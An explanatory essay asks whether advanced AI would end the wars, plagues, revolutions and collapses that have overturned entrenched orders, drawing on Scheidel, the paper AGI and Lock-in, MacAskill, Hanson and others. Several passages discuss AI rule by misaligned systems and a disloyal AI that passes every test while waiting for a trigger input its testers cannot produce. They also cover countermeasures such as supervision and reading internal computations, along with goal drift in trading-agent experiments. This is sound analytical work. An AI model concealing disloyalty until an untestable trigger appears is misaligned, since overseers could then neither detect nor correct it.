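# Would advanced AI end the wars, plagues, revolutions and collapses that overturn entrenched orders?

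## What a historical reset is, and how one overturns an order

A historical reset is an event that takes power or wealth from the people who hold it, on a scale that ordinary politics does not reach. Examples include the fall of the western Roman Empire, the Russian Revolution and the Black Death, the plague that killed about a third of Europe's people from the 1340s on. A reset overturns an order, which is a lasting arrangement of who rules, who owns what and whose values prevail. Artificial intelligence might change how often resets happen and what they do to the people in charge.

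### Scheidel's four levellers

The best-known account of resets is *The Great Leveler* (2017), a survey of economic inequality from the Stone Age to the present by Walter Scheidel, a historian of ancient Rome at Stanford University. He traces every major case of levelling, meaning a large fall in inequality of income or wealth, to four forces: mass-mobilisation war, transformative revolution, state collapse and lethal pandemic. In *Throughout history, only violent and catastrophic events have significantly cut inequality*, an extract from the book, Scheidel (2017) argues that land reform, financial crises and democracy have reduced inequality far less on their own.

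Many disasters are not resets. Most wars enriched the winners at the losers' expense and had no other regular effect. The two world wars reduced inequality because they drew in the whole of society. Governments drafted a large share of the population, taxed top incomes at rates as high as 90 per cent and controlled rents and dividends, while inflation eroded the savings of people who lived off bonds. On the eve of the First World War, the richest 1 per cent held almost three-quarters of private wealth in England and in France, according to Scheidel's Aeon essay, reposted by TRANSCEND Media Service as *The Bloodstained Levelers* (2017). In the UK, the richest tenth held more than 90 per cent of wealth before that war, according to Quartz. A century later, they held a little over half. Part of that fall came after the fighting, as voters and newly strong trade unions turned wartime taxes towards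 welfare.

The world wars also set off the revolutions that reduced inequality most. Lenin's and Mao's governments seized the property of the rich, often killed them, and then set wages and prices through central planning. Earlier peasant revolts were common but usually failed.

State collapse is a much older leveller. The rich held state offices and relied on the state's protection, so when it fell everybody lost, but the rich lost most. Between 200 BCE and 100 CE, the largest Roman fortunes grew almost a hundredfold while the empire's population grew tenfold. Those fortunes vanished with the western empire in the fifth century. *Is catastrophe the only cure for inequality?* (Eaton, 2017) repeats the book's detail that Roman aristocrats came to depend on handouts from the pope. Pandemics instead killed workers while sparing land and buildings, so the survivors could charge more for their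 labour.

The effects wore off each time. New states replaced the fallen ones and populations grew back. By 1300, Christian Europe was probably about as unequal as it had been under Rome.

Historians dispute how necessary the violence was. Hoyer (2018), in *Pulling a Little Optimism Out of a Very Grim Account*, points to wartime Portugal and to several Latin American countries in the 1950s and 1960s, where inequality fell without a comparable shock of their own. A critical review in *Inference* adds the small-farm city-states of ancient Greece. Scheidel grants that peaceful reform can reduce inequality at the margins, so the dispute is mostly about how large that reduction can be.

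### Why he thinks the four have receded

Scheidel expects that none of the four will return soon, and he did not assume in reaching that view that machines will ever match humans at every task.

Scheidel told Quartz that a big war today would be quick, high-tech, expensive and disruptive, but would not involve the mass mobilisation that reduced inequality after 1914. The alternative, according to a summary of the book's last chapter by Duncan Green of the charity Oxfam, is a war lethal enough to wipe out humanity (Green (2017), in *The Great Leveller*). This reasoning led to the book's most notorious sentence: "Only all-out thermonuclear war might fundamentally reset the existing distribution of resources." Scheidel complained to Eaton that critics had taken it out of context. He had been asking what kind of future war would reduce inequality, not recommending that anyone wait for it.

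Few people now want to repeat the revolutions of the big communist countries, and the fear of revolution has faded too. VICE's interview *One Recipe for a More Equal World* notes that inequality began to climb in earnest around the end of the Cold War, when elites could worry less about rival systems. States still collapse (the interview's example is Somalia), but mostly in poorer countries, where a collapse has little effect on global inequality.

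He argues that modern medicine responds fast enough to make a global plague unlikely. He also argues that even if one killed a tenth of the population, employers could build more robots, and inequality might end up higher than before. His one reservation overall is that climate change could bring wars, plagues, revolutions and collapses back in "through the back door".

These are a historian's judgements about trends, mostly from 2017, and he gives no probabilities. Three years later, Covid-19 spread despite the quick medical response, though it killed a far smaller share of people than the Black Death did. In describing the 2025 edition of Scheidel's *The Great Leveler*, the publisher still says that the violence of the past has diminished and that the outlook for equality is therefore gloomy.

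### The shock and the overturning step

Advanced AI could keep a plague from overturning an order in two separate ways. Fast medicine could prevent the plague. If a plague still came and killed workers, robots could replace them, letting landlords and employers keep their position.

Every reset has two parts, a shock and an overturning step. The shock is the triggering event, such as a war, an epidemic or an uprising. The overturning step is the way the shock dislodges the order. In a plague, for example, so many workers die that the survivors can demand higher wages. AI can prevent a reset by stopping either part. A vaccine that an AI system designed within days would stop the shock. Machines that took over the dead workers' jobs would stop the overturning step but not the epidemic. Those in power keep their position in both cases, so the difference matters little to them. It matters enormously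 to everyone else, because in the second case people still die and no wealth or power passes to the survivors.

Many shocks in history have failed to make wealth or incomes more equal. The Napoleonic wars and the American Civil War had mixed effects on the distribution of wealth, and civil wars in developing countries tend to make incomes more unequal. Rulers have also tried to prevent shocks from reducing inequality. After the great plagues, they issued edicts to hold wages down. Scheidel concludes that such efforts "often failed", so some may have worked.

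War or revolution in one country can also change the order in others. When Fidel Castro expropriated the rich in Cuba, the rich in Peru, Chile and Mexico had to ask whether they were next, and Scheidel told VICE that in many cases they embraced reform. Sweden stayed out of both world wars, but Axis powers surrounded it in the second, and it mobilised, rationed and taxed much as the combatants did. So an order can face less pressure to change merely because its neighbours have become safer.

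Scientific American's *Is Nuclear War the Only Cure for Inequality?* quotes a review in which the economist Gregory Clark called Scheidel's factors "descriptive regularities, not mechanisms" and concluded that any projection from them is uncertain. His criticism seems right if the evidence is only a count of cases. It is weaker for plague, because few steps lead from deaths to lost rents and Scheidel traces each one. The world wars are more open to it, since taxes, inflation, bombing and a sense of shared sacrifice all worked at once. It is hard to tell which of these an AI-equipped state would have to do without before a great war stopped reducing inequality.

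### Wealth, rulers and values

Scheidel measures how wealth and income are distributed. A reset can also change who rules or which values prevail, and an event may change one of the three without changing the others.

The Black Death moved wealth towards workers, and in the 1390s the chronicler Henry Knighton complained that labourers ignored the king's command, but the English monarchy survived. The Nazi takeover brought in new rulers with a new creed, but Scheidel told Quartz that they had no real interest in greater equality beyond the rhetoric. The French Revolution killed a few thousand rich people, but its leaders supported private property throughout, so it reduced inequality only modestly compared with how much it changed politics. The communist revolutions changed the distribution of wealth, the rulers and the creed.

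Values can also shift without a shock. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a paper on whether AI could make institutions last for millions of years, gives two examples. Farming packed people together and favoured hierarchical rule, and probably made people more accepting of hierarchy. The printing press helped to spread Protestantism. A ruler's death can also change the values in power, since a successor may think differently even when the succession is orderly and no property changes hands.

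So Scheidel's record is strong evidence about wealth, weaker evidence about rulers, and hardly any evidence about values. Advanced AI might freeze the distribution of property while successions and religious conversions continued as before. In that case, the claim that it would "end the resets" would be true of wealth but false of rulers and values.

### Several risks at once

An order faces all its dangers together, and this makes the effect of removing some of them easy to misjudge. Suppose that mechanism $i$ (war, say) produces shocks at a rate of $r_i$ a year, and that each such shock has a chance $p_i$ of overturning the order. The yearly chance of being overturned is then roughly the sum

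$$h = \sum_i r_i \, p_i,$$

and the chance of surviving $T$ years is $(1-h)^T$. (The plain sum is accurate enough while every term is small.) The shock is in $r$ and the overturning step is in $p$. Halving either one halves the term, and bringing either to zero removes it.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose four mechanisms contribute equally to a 1 in 200 risk each year that an order is overturned. Each then contributes 1 in 800, for example because its shock comes once a century and has a one in eight chance of overturning the order.

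| Mechanisms left | Yearly risk | Average life of the order | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 200 | 200 years | 0.7% |
| 3 | 1 in 267 | 267 years | 2.3% |
| 2 | 1 in 400 | 400 years | 8% |
| 1 | 1 in 800 | 800 years | 29% |

Removing the first mechanism barely improves the order's chance of surviving a thousand years. Removing three raises that chance about fortyfold, but the order will still probably fall within that time. Its chance of surviving ten thousand years is then about 4 in a million. Ending most resets therefore lengthens an order's life, but making it permanent requires removing the last mechanism as thoroughly as the first.

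The formula simplifies in two important ways. It treats the mechanisms as separate, but the biggest wars set off the biggest revolutions, so preventing the wars would also prevent some of the revolutions. It also holds the rates constant. A new danger with an annual rate of 3 in 800 would cancel the whole gain from removing three old ones, and a general speeding-up of technology and politics could raise every $r$ at once. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, people could see a lot of turmoil in a single year if wars and shifts of power sped up in step with faster-thinking machines.

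### Lock-in, AGI, alignment and dominant power

An order can last a long time without being locked in. Lock-in is a point after which some important feature of the long-run future is far less uncertain than before. Human extinction would count. The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier defined lock-in by whether key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". *AGI and Lock-in* avoids that wording because how hard something is to change depends on who is trying to change it, which is awkward when some of the actors are AI systems built to dislike certain changes. The paper admits that its own definition, based on uncertainty, does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze society from the settled view of people who have thought for a long time and would still listen.

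In the paper's most serious case, the values of all powerful actors are locked in for at least millions of years. By the formula above, an even chance of lasting one million years requires a yearly risk of about 1 in 1.4 million. That is about 1,800 times lower than the 1 in 800 risk that remained after three of the four mechanisms were removed.

The argument that anything could bring the risk so low rests on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. The definition doesn't require superhuman genius. AGI matters here because an order that had it would no longer need people for any job on which its survival depends, including soldier and official.

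Whether that helps the order depends on alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. Human subordinates' loyalty has limits because they have desires of their own, such as for safety or status. An aligned system might have no such rival desires, and its owners could copy it and test it in simulated crises before trusting it. Nobody has yet solved alignment. If it stays unsolved while AI systems grow more capable and more numerous, then according to the paper, business as usual probably would not return, and misaligned AI could end up ruling instead of people.

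Finally, a dominant power is a state, company or coalition whose military and economic strength nobody can contest. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that it is technically feasible for a dominant power with aligned AGI to preserve an order for millions of years, but mostly leaves open how likely it is that anyone would build such an order.

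## The view that advanced AI would end the resets

Some researchers think AI could remove every danger that has overturned orders in the past. The most detailed case is *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They consider an institution, such as a world government, that wants a particular set of values to prevail indefinitely. It would have to store those values without loss, act on them faithfully for as long as it lasted, and keep outsiders from interfering. They argue that AGI would make all three feasible.

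Writing already lets values outlive the people who hold them, but it records too little. Nobody can ask the Bible's writers what they think of modern technology. An institution with AGI could store a whole mind and put new questions to it. The mind might be a digital copy of a human brain, or an AI system that had discussed hard cases at length with the institution's founders.

Error correction can keep such a record exact. The simplest method is to keep several copies and regularly restore each to the majority version. Suppose each of five copies has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a given bit wrong between checks. At least three must get it wrong at the same check to corrupt the bit, which happens about once in 100 million checks. Extra copies lower the chance exponentially, and keeping them far apart stops a single disaster from destroying them all.

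### Four past causes of instability

Stored values don't help a government that falls. The three authors name four things that have destabilised governments and explain why each could end.

- Foreign intervention: Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before other states defeated it, but a world government would have no foreign enemies.
- Ageing and death: new leaders and new generations bring new views, but AI systems do not age, and medicine might stop people from ageing too.
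- New technology that favours new values: this would end once people had invented everything important, and it might stop mattering sooner if one coalition were already too strong for any newcomer to overtake.
- Internal rebellion: coups and revolutions often succeed because soldiers join them or stand aside, and AI soldiers aligned with the regime would do neither.

A loyal AI army might not prevent uprisings, but it would keep them from overturning the government, because the rebels would have to defeat it outright. A world government would prevent invasion, and it would also leave its subjects no foreigners to envy. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier.

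The list is meant to show that past instability is weak evidence about a world with AGI. It is not presented as complete.

### How an institution could keep its values from drifting

Storing an AI system perfectly does not guarantee that it will stay loyal. A system that acts in the world has to learn new facts and adjust its habits, and this kind of learning sometimes changes what humans want. If an AI system's values are spread through its habits of thought, as human values seem to be, learning could change them too. It might also change the concepts in which the system understands its goal.

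Suppose that an institution exists to preserve democracy, and that it must decide whether AI systems able to copy themselves should have the vote. The founders never considered the question. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests a procedure along these lines:

1. The institution restarts the original stored mind, which has had no experiences that could have changed its values. It tells this mind only what it needs to know to judge the case.
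2. It does the same with many more copies and briefs each one differently, for example by presenting the arguments in another order. The copies can advise on how to brief further copies.
3. The copies compare their conclusions and discuss them. If the verdict depends on the order of the arguments, something has probably gone wrong. Another warning sign is that a less informed copy hears a fair summary of a better informed copy's reasoning and is sure that it breaks a rule they both meant to keep.
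4. The systems that do everyday work follow the resulting judgment. The institution often resets them to a state that it has tested thoroughly. Some jobs, such as research, need long experience, so copies with less exposure supervise the researchers and approve each new design.
5. Where drift is random, many systems with slightly different backgrounds decide independently and the majority wins.

Majority votes help only when the errors are independent, as they are with the damaged bits. A bad argument that persuades one copy of a mind may well persuade the others, however many vote. The paper accepts that some inputs could mislead its proposed AI systems in this way. A cautious institution could then choose a safe but inferior option and train simple AI systems to recognise the troublesome argument and keep it away from the rest. At the extreme, it could ban philosophy, or halt technology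 so that no new dilemmas arose. This might work, but an institution that froze its technology too early could not leave Earth before the Sun made it uninhabitable.

A disloyal system could also behave well in every test and wait for an input that the testers cannot produce, such as the factors of a particular huge number that nobody has managed to factorise. The system could check the factors by multiplying them, but the testers could not supply them in a simulation. The paper proposes supervising systems whenever such an unprecedented input appears, and using tools that read their internal computations. It considers it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay enough could build AGI that is transparent in this way.

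*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) provides some early experimental evidence about drift. Language models managed a fictional hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation, with the goal of maximising its profits. Recent models kept to the goal even under pressure to abandon it. But when they were given the record of a weaker model that had drifted, they often continued the drift instead of correcting it. A freshly restarted mind would face the same danger if its briefing came from systems that had drifted. That supports the advice to tell it as little as possible and to brief several copies separately. Today's models are far from AGI, though, and a trading simulation is weak evidence about how an AI would govern over millions of years.

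### From feasible to likely

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the arguments about storage and outside disruption solid. They are less sure about alignment and drift. They know of no credible objection to total stability there, but cannot exclude every source of change. They are most confident that a society could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could last that long while stagnating completely. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and they consider a probability of at least 20 per cent fairly robust.

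Those are judgements about feasibility. The authors allow that almost nobody might choose to build an institution they could not later change, but they give one general reason to expect lasting stability eventually. If society has a fixed chance each year of entering a state it never leaves, its chance of avoiding every such state shrinks towards zero over time, just as an order's chance of surviving does. With a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, fewer than 1 in 20,000 societies would have avoided such a state after 10,000 years. The yearly chance could change, but the authors argue that if it fell permanently to almost nothing, some feature of society must already have become stable.

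The philosopher William MacAskill makes a stronger claim in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He thinks events within our lifetimes are reasonably likely to shape the future for as long as civilisation lasts. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always leaves the ball in a single slot, to answer the objection that history has always been in flux and so the effects of anything done now should fade.

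The analogy shows only that past change does not guarantee future change. A roulette ball settles because friction slows it, so the argument needs a reason for historical change to slow. MacAskill argues that change has depended on people's limited control over the future. They die, they cannot fix the next generation's values, and the institutions they leave behind stop representing them. AI could remove each of these limits. A government could restart its original constitutional AI to check on the later ones, which he compares to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, rather than the Supreme Court, what the US Constitution means. A dictator who could design his subjects' preferences would not need to watch them, because he would know that they would never rebel.

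MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures the spread of possible outcomes in squared units, so a fall of a third would leave the standard deviation, a more intuitive measure, at $\sqrt{2/3}$, or about 82 per cent, of its present level. Most of the uncertainty would therefore remain. The estimate is also an average over different ways the century could go, so a one in three chance that everything is settled by 2100, and a two in three chance that nothing is, would produce the same figure.

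He writes in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the essay, that he is "not very confident" the events will occur. He sees a more than 1 in 3 chance that an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement, will begin within ten years.

### Lock-in escape velocity

An order can become permanent in stages. MacAskill imagines a new world government whose leaders can probably hold power for 10 years. They use that time to make it very likely that they will last another 20, and use the 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come long before anyone has the technology for permanent rule. *AGI and Lock-in* describes a similar process and adds that the rulers could begin without deciding which values they wanted to preserve.

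Suppose the leaders have a 95 per cent chance of surviving each period, and that the first period lasts ten years and each later one is twice as long as the one before. Seventeen periods add up to about 1.3 million years, and the leaders' chance of surviving them all is $0.95^{17}$, or about 42 per cent. If the yearly risk instead stayed where it was in the first ten years, they would have only a 0.6 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. To keep the risk per period constant, the leaders have to halve their yearly risk each time the period doubles. Better AI might let them do that for a while, but MacAskill gives no reason to think that each halving would be as easy as the one before.

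He has better evidence that rulers would try. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had vanished from Europe by 1350. An intelligence explosion would also give rulers respectable reasons to try. Mass surveillance, for instance, could help catch people making biological weapons, and it would also help keep the government in power.

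### A permanently static society

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine reach a similar conclusion about wealth in The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays on AI and economic power. They warn that society could become "permanently static". At present, outsiders can rise because talent is hard to buy. Gifted people are rare and hard for investors to recognise, and many care more about their work than about the pay. If AI replaced human labour, anyone with enough money could buy as many copies of the best researcher as they liked. A venture capital fund could start hundreds of companies run by AI without looking for human founders.

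Drago and Laine do not expect governments to reduce inequality, and they cite Scheidel's history in support. In their best case, society resembles a much richer, more unequal and entirely static Norway, where everyone lives well but nobody without capital can affect the wider world. People would explain a family's position by saying that an uncle once worked at OpenAI, much as aristocrats trace theirs to an ancestor who fought at Bosworth Field.

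This is a good argument that ordinary social mobility might end, but a weaker one that resets would. If only catastrophes have levelled wealth, a catastrophe could still do so in a society without peaceful reform, and Drago and Laine do not show that AI would prevent catastrophes. They mention two possible exceptions: a coup by whoever controls an AI army, and a "Napoleon-of-the-drones" who defeats established armies cheaply.

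Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality keeps growing until a shock, such as a large war or a spendthrift heir, resets it. They think he was wrong about the past, when extra capital tended to raise wages, but will be right once machines can do all the work. If AI also "is used to lock in a more stable world", or lets people control the fortunes they leave behind, then "the clock-resetting shocks could disappear". Nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest at the transition to full automation, or to their heirs.

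Trammell and Patel suggest that full automation might take the Gini coefficient to around 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. It is 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution, and the highest ever recorded for a country's incomes is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. In practice, Trammell and Patel expect the rich to save at a higher rate and earn higher returns.

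Individual fortunes would still rise and fall, but the gap between owners and everyone else would last longer than the ranking among owners. Suppose capital earns 20 per cent a year, and one family reinvests 90 per cent of its income while another reinvests 80 per cent. Over a century, the first family's fortune would multiply about 5.5 times as much as the second's, so it could start with a fifth of the second family's wealth and still overtake it.

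Trammell and Patel expect the shocks to disappear if the world becomes more stable, but they do not argue at length that AI would make it so. Critics have mostly focused on other points. The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, discusses their forecast that labour's share of income will fall to zero and their call for a global tax on capital. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, does list the stable world among their assumptions, and thinks central parts of what they assume are unlikely to hold. A commenter on the essay objects that AI systems would end up owning the capital, because they would understand new kinds of investment better than any human heir.

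Trammell and Patel do not think the outcome is inevitable either. They argue that redistribution should become easier while democracy lasts, since people would no longer need high pay to motivate them to work hard. The main obstacle is that capital can move to whichever country taxes it least, so governments would have to coordinate worldwide. If they did, inequality could fall sharply without any of Scheidel's four levellers.

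### Alignment and a dominant power

Most versions of this view assume that somebody solves alignment. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that this problem would be easier for a regime seeking permanence than it might seem. The regime would need only human-level AI, and its systems could be slow and expensive, because a dominant power could ban faster but less reliable ones. It could also accept AI whose values differed slightly from its own, since the values of human successors would drift too.

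Only a regime that already dominates can impose the ban, though. Before it dominates, it has to compete with others who may deploy less reliable AI because it works better or is ready sooner. The problem therefore gets easier only after the most dangerous period is over.

The authors argue that unsolved alignment would probably end in rule by misaligned AI, which is a fair answer to anyone who expects it simply to bring back the old pattern of resets. But every existing order would fall in that case, and the authors do not discuss whether AI rulers would themselves be stable. Alignment might also work well enough for AI to run armies and ministries but still fail now and then. The authors suggest that supervision and backup systems could cover such lapses, which again depends on the failures not all happening together.

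The other large assumption is a dominant power. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse show how a small lead could produce one if growth kept accelerating. Suppose two economies follow the same path, $E(t) = e^{t^n}$, but one is ahead by a time $c$. The leader's economy is then larger by a factor of

$$R(t) = e^{(t+c)^n - t^n}.$$

When $n = 1$, growth is exponential and the ratio never changes. With $n = 2$ and $c = 1$, the leader is about 20 times larger than the follower at $t = 1$ and about 150 times larger at $t = 2$. In this toy model, the follower never copies the leader's technology or interferes with its growth. MacAskill still expects one country or alliance to become far more powerful than the rest after an intelligence explosion.

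Rivals could also create a dominant power by agreement. Two countries might sign a treaty and build their armies and police from AI systems aligned with its terms. Each country would need to inspect the other's systems well enough to trust them, which nobody can yet do.

A reader of MacAskill's summary asked what would happen if several undying institutions with conflicting values competed, and whether natural selection would take over. His essay describes one way they could coexist. If defending territory became much easier than taking it, each could keep what it had indefinitely, even without a dominant power. If attacking stayed easy, they could still conquer one another.

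## The view that orders would keep being overturned

Other researchers and critics expect power to remain open to challenge, because AI would help challengers as well as rulers. Machines loyal to rulers might make each attempt to overturn an order less likely to succeed, but there could be many more attempts, and new technology could keep giving outsiders the means to try, including very destructive weapons.

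### More upheaval in each year

AI systems could think much faster than people, since transistors send signals orders of magnitude faster than neurons. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, faster thinking would speed up the technological progress and social processes that largely cause wars and shifts of power.

Suppose that an order has a 1 in 200 chance of falling each year. If AI makes everything happen ten times as fast, the chance rises to 1 in 20. If AI also makes each shock ten times less likely to dislodge the rulers, the chance returns to 1 in 200, and the order is no safer than before. In general, if events speed up by a factor $s$ and rulers become $k$ times better at surviving each shock, the yearly risk $h$ becomes

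$$h' = \frac{s}{k}\,h.$$

Rulers gain only if $k$ is larger than $s$. With a tenfold speed-up and no improvement in their defences, somebody who lives 70 years would have a 97 per cent chance of seeing a reset, instead of 30 per cent. For an order to have an even chance of lasting a million years, its risk would have to fall about 70,000-fold instead of 7,000-fold.

However, AI would speed up thinking much more than harvests, epidemics or the building of warships, so assuming a uniform speed-up is too simple. If only half of the original risk rose tenfold, the total risk would be about 1 in 36. Rulers' defences would speed up too, but that would only help them keep pace. Police who find a plot ten times as fast are no more likely to stop plotters who also work ten times as fast, and they face ten times as many plots.

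*AGI and Lock-in* accepts that events could speed up but draws the opposite conclusion. Leaders who wanted to keep their power, or just to avoid a violent death, would have to make society far more stable than it would otherwise be. They might set up central enforcement of international agreements, or reorganise governments to continuously check the AI systems they depended on. Making society even more stable might then be easy, although the paper allows that it could instead get harder. AI could also make society so rich that stability would be one of the few things still worth spending more on.

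This gives rulers a motive, but they might not have time. If their risk of losing power is 1 in 20 each year, they have about a 21 per cent chance of still being in power at the end of a 30-year programme of reform. If AI lets them finish in three years, the chance is 86 per cent. So the argument depends on whether building institutions speeds up as much as upheaval does. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that getting rival powers to agree would be a larger obstacle than the cost, and faster thinking may not make rivals trust each other sooner.

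### New technologies and new elites

New technology can change who has power as well as how fast events move. People whose values suit an invention may gain influence, and others may copy them because their practices work. An invention can also change which ideas spread easily, as when printing helped Protestantism spread.

Rulers can refuse a technology, but this is much harder when rivals have it. While Japan was isolated, it almost completely suppressed the use of guns. After an American fleet arrived in 1853, the government rearmed, presumably because it feared a conflict with well-armed outsiders. An order without foreign rivals might have kept the ban.

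In Drago and Laine's static society, money can buy any amount of labour, so the people who start with money stay on top. One reply is that "capital" is too broad a category for us to predict from it who will stay on top. Once anybody can buy AI labour, the scarce things will be whatever AI needs, such as chips, electricity and rare earth minerals. The owners of an ice cream van and a rare earth refinery both have capital, but only the refinery owner has something AI companies badly want. Nvidia has already become one of the world's most valuable companies by selling them chips.

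New bottlenecks could also divide groups that now share interests. Walmart and Amazon both benefit when shoppers have more money. If AI took people's jobs and their spending shrank, the two companies would fight over what was left. Amazon could also sell computing power to AI developers, so its interests might diverge from an ordinary retailer's.

But chip factories and power stations are capital too. A shift in bottlenecks can make one owner richer than another without helping people who own no capital. Such a shift would be a reset only if it moved wealth or power on a very large scale, as it might if chip-makers displaced the people who now run governments. Cheap AI could help poorer people more directly. Somebody who cannot afford a legal team might use an AI model to withstand a rich opponent's attempt to drag out a lawsuit. That advantage would shrink wherever the side that buys more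 AI labour wins.

### Competition among undying rivals

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson objects to the idea of lock-in itself. MacAskill had argued in his book *What We Owe the Future* that AI systems never age and so could let somebody's values rule forever. Hanson replies that living forever is not enough to take over the world. He notes that until recently people thought individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete all the time.

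Hanson also thinks that living forever is not enough to keep one's values. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, but their values often change greatly. Software doesn't die either, but it "consistently rots". A permanent order would therefore need a power that somehow kept its values stable and also conquered everybody else. Hanson finds only one scenario in the book that might produce such a power, in which a single AI system quickly becomes far more capable than all of humanity combined, and he doubts that this will happen.

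The comparison with software is weaker than it looks. A program stops working because the machines, users and other programs around it change, not because its code decays, and a world government with no rivals could slow those changes. Firms and nations change partly because their members leave or die, which AI staff need not do. So drift is most dangerous to an order that still has competitors. MacAskill has since described ways to reach dominance without a sudden leap by one system, such as a treaty between great powers or economic growth that widens a small lead. Hanson is still right that immortal AI does not by itself end competition.

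Competition could eventually stop values from changing even while it continued to overturn rulers. Hanson points out that if many groups compete for long enough in a stable universe, the values that best help them survive may become the most common and stay that way. New governments would then hold much the same values as the ones they replaced.

Hanson expects this to take much longer than convergence under a central authority, and he worries that people will create such an authority to prevent it. MacAskill's book suggested international rules to stop any country from becoming too populous, and perhaps centuries of reflection before humanity made irreversible choices. Hanson thinks a body strong enough to enforce these measures could end up freezing values itself. His argument therefore gives a reason to expect turnover for as long as nobody suppresses competition, but he doesn't predict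 that every future order will fall.

*AGI and Lock-in* explains why competition might stop favouring particular values. Human values limit what people will do, so a pacifist movement, for example, is bad at fighting wars. An aligned AI system could use the most effective tactics whatever its final goal, because winning helps with almost any goal. A democracy and a theocracy might then fight with the same weapons and equally loyal soldiers. One could still conquer the other because it was luckier or started with more resources, so rulers could keep falling even if no set of values had an advantage. This argument depends on alignment working equally well for every goal, which nobody has shown.

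### Turnover at the AI frontier

Competition between AI companies provides some current evidence about how long a technical lead lasts. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of what language models can do. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 newer models took the lead and kept it for a median of about seven weeks.

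The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead "changed hands 17 times", but OpenAI was often overtaking itself. A newer table from Epoch AI also shows 17 record-setting models after GPT-4. OpenAI made 12, Anthropic three and Google two. The lead passed from one company to another nine times, and some margins were tiny. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 overtook OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points, although the uncertainty in each score is several points. An earlier edition of the index put Claude Fable 5 behind by 0.3 points.

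Google's record is some evidence against the claim that money alone can buy success. Google invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, makes its own AI chips and has enormous profits, but it set only two of the 17 records. But OpenAI and Anthropic have also raised vast sums, and all three companies still compete for scarce human researchers. Drago and Laine's argument is about what happens when those researchers are no longer scarce.

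Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, trailed the best closed models by an average of only four months between January and May 2026. Epoch counted an open model as having caught up once its score was close enough to an older closed model's that the difference might be chance. If the open model has to beat that score, the gap is six months. The real gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies do not release all of their best closed models.

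This turnover is not good evidence that states will continue to overtake one another. According to Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The American government does not lose power when Anthropic overtakes OpenAI, and an investor with equal stakes in both might be barely affected. It is also much harder for a population to replace the army that rules it than for a business to switch AI models, which can take an afternoon. The turnover does show that a technical lead of nearly a year did not give OpenAI lasting control of the industry.

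### Whether the strongest coalition could adopt every invention

Someone who expects lock-in can accept all of this and still think the turnover will end once one coalition is far enough ahead. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that a new technology changes who wins only when the contenders start out roughly equal. A coalition that already dominated could adopt the technology before rivals used it to catch up.

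Suppose a coalition has 99 times the resources of a newcomer, and the newcomer invents something that doubles its own resources every year while the coalition's stay the same. If the coalition copies the invention after four months, the newcomer will have grown by only 26 per cent. It would have needed more than six and a half years without being copied to catch up. If the two had started with equal resources, the same four months would have given the inventor a 26 per cent advantage, which might decide a war.

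This reply works only if the coalition can copy what it needs in time. The most advanced AI may be hard to copy safely, and the coalition might not be able to use its own systems to work out what a much more capable rival system was doing. It might therefore have to stay at the frontier of AI or ban any AI more advanced than its own.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because a hack that would do limited damage today might cause worldwide problems if power were more centralised. AI already seems to be finding software flaws at scale. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June 2026. That was more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the release of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can discover such flaws on its own. Anthropic's partners were using the model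 to fix bugs as well as find them, so AI that finds flaws may help a dominant coalition as much as its attackers.

A coalition could also adopt an invention and still lose control to some of its own members. If computing power became the main source of military strength, for example, the people who ran the data centres might push the generals aside. Loyal AI would not prevent this unless the members had first agreed on whose orders it should follow.

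The clearest test would be a major invention made outside a coalition that already dominated. The result would support lock-in if the coalition adopted the invention and stayed in charge, but it would support the view that orders stay contestable if the inventors took power or forced the coalition to share it. No such coalition exists yet, so for now it is more useful to watch whether followers catch up faster as AI progress speeds up.

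The leading models have gained about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index since September 2024, so a follower seven months behind trails by about 8 points. If the leaders progressed ten times faster and followers stayed seven months behind, the gap would grow to about 80 points, more than twice the distance from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. If followers also caught up ten times faster, they would be three weeks behind and the gap would stay at 8 points.

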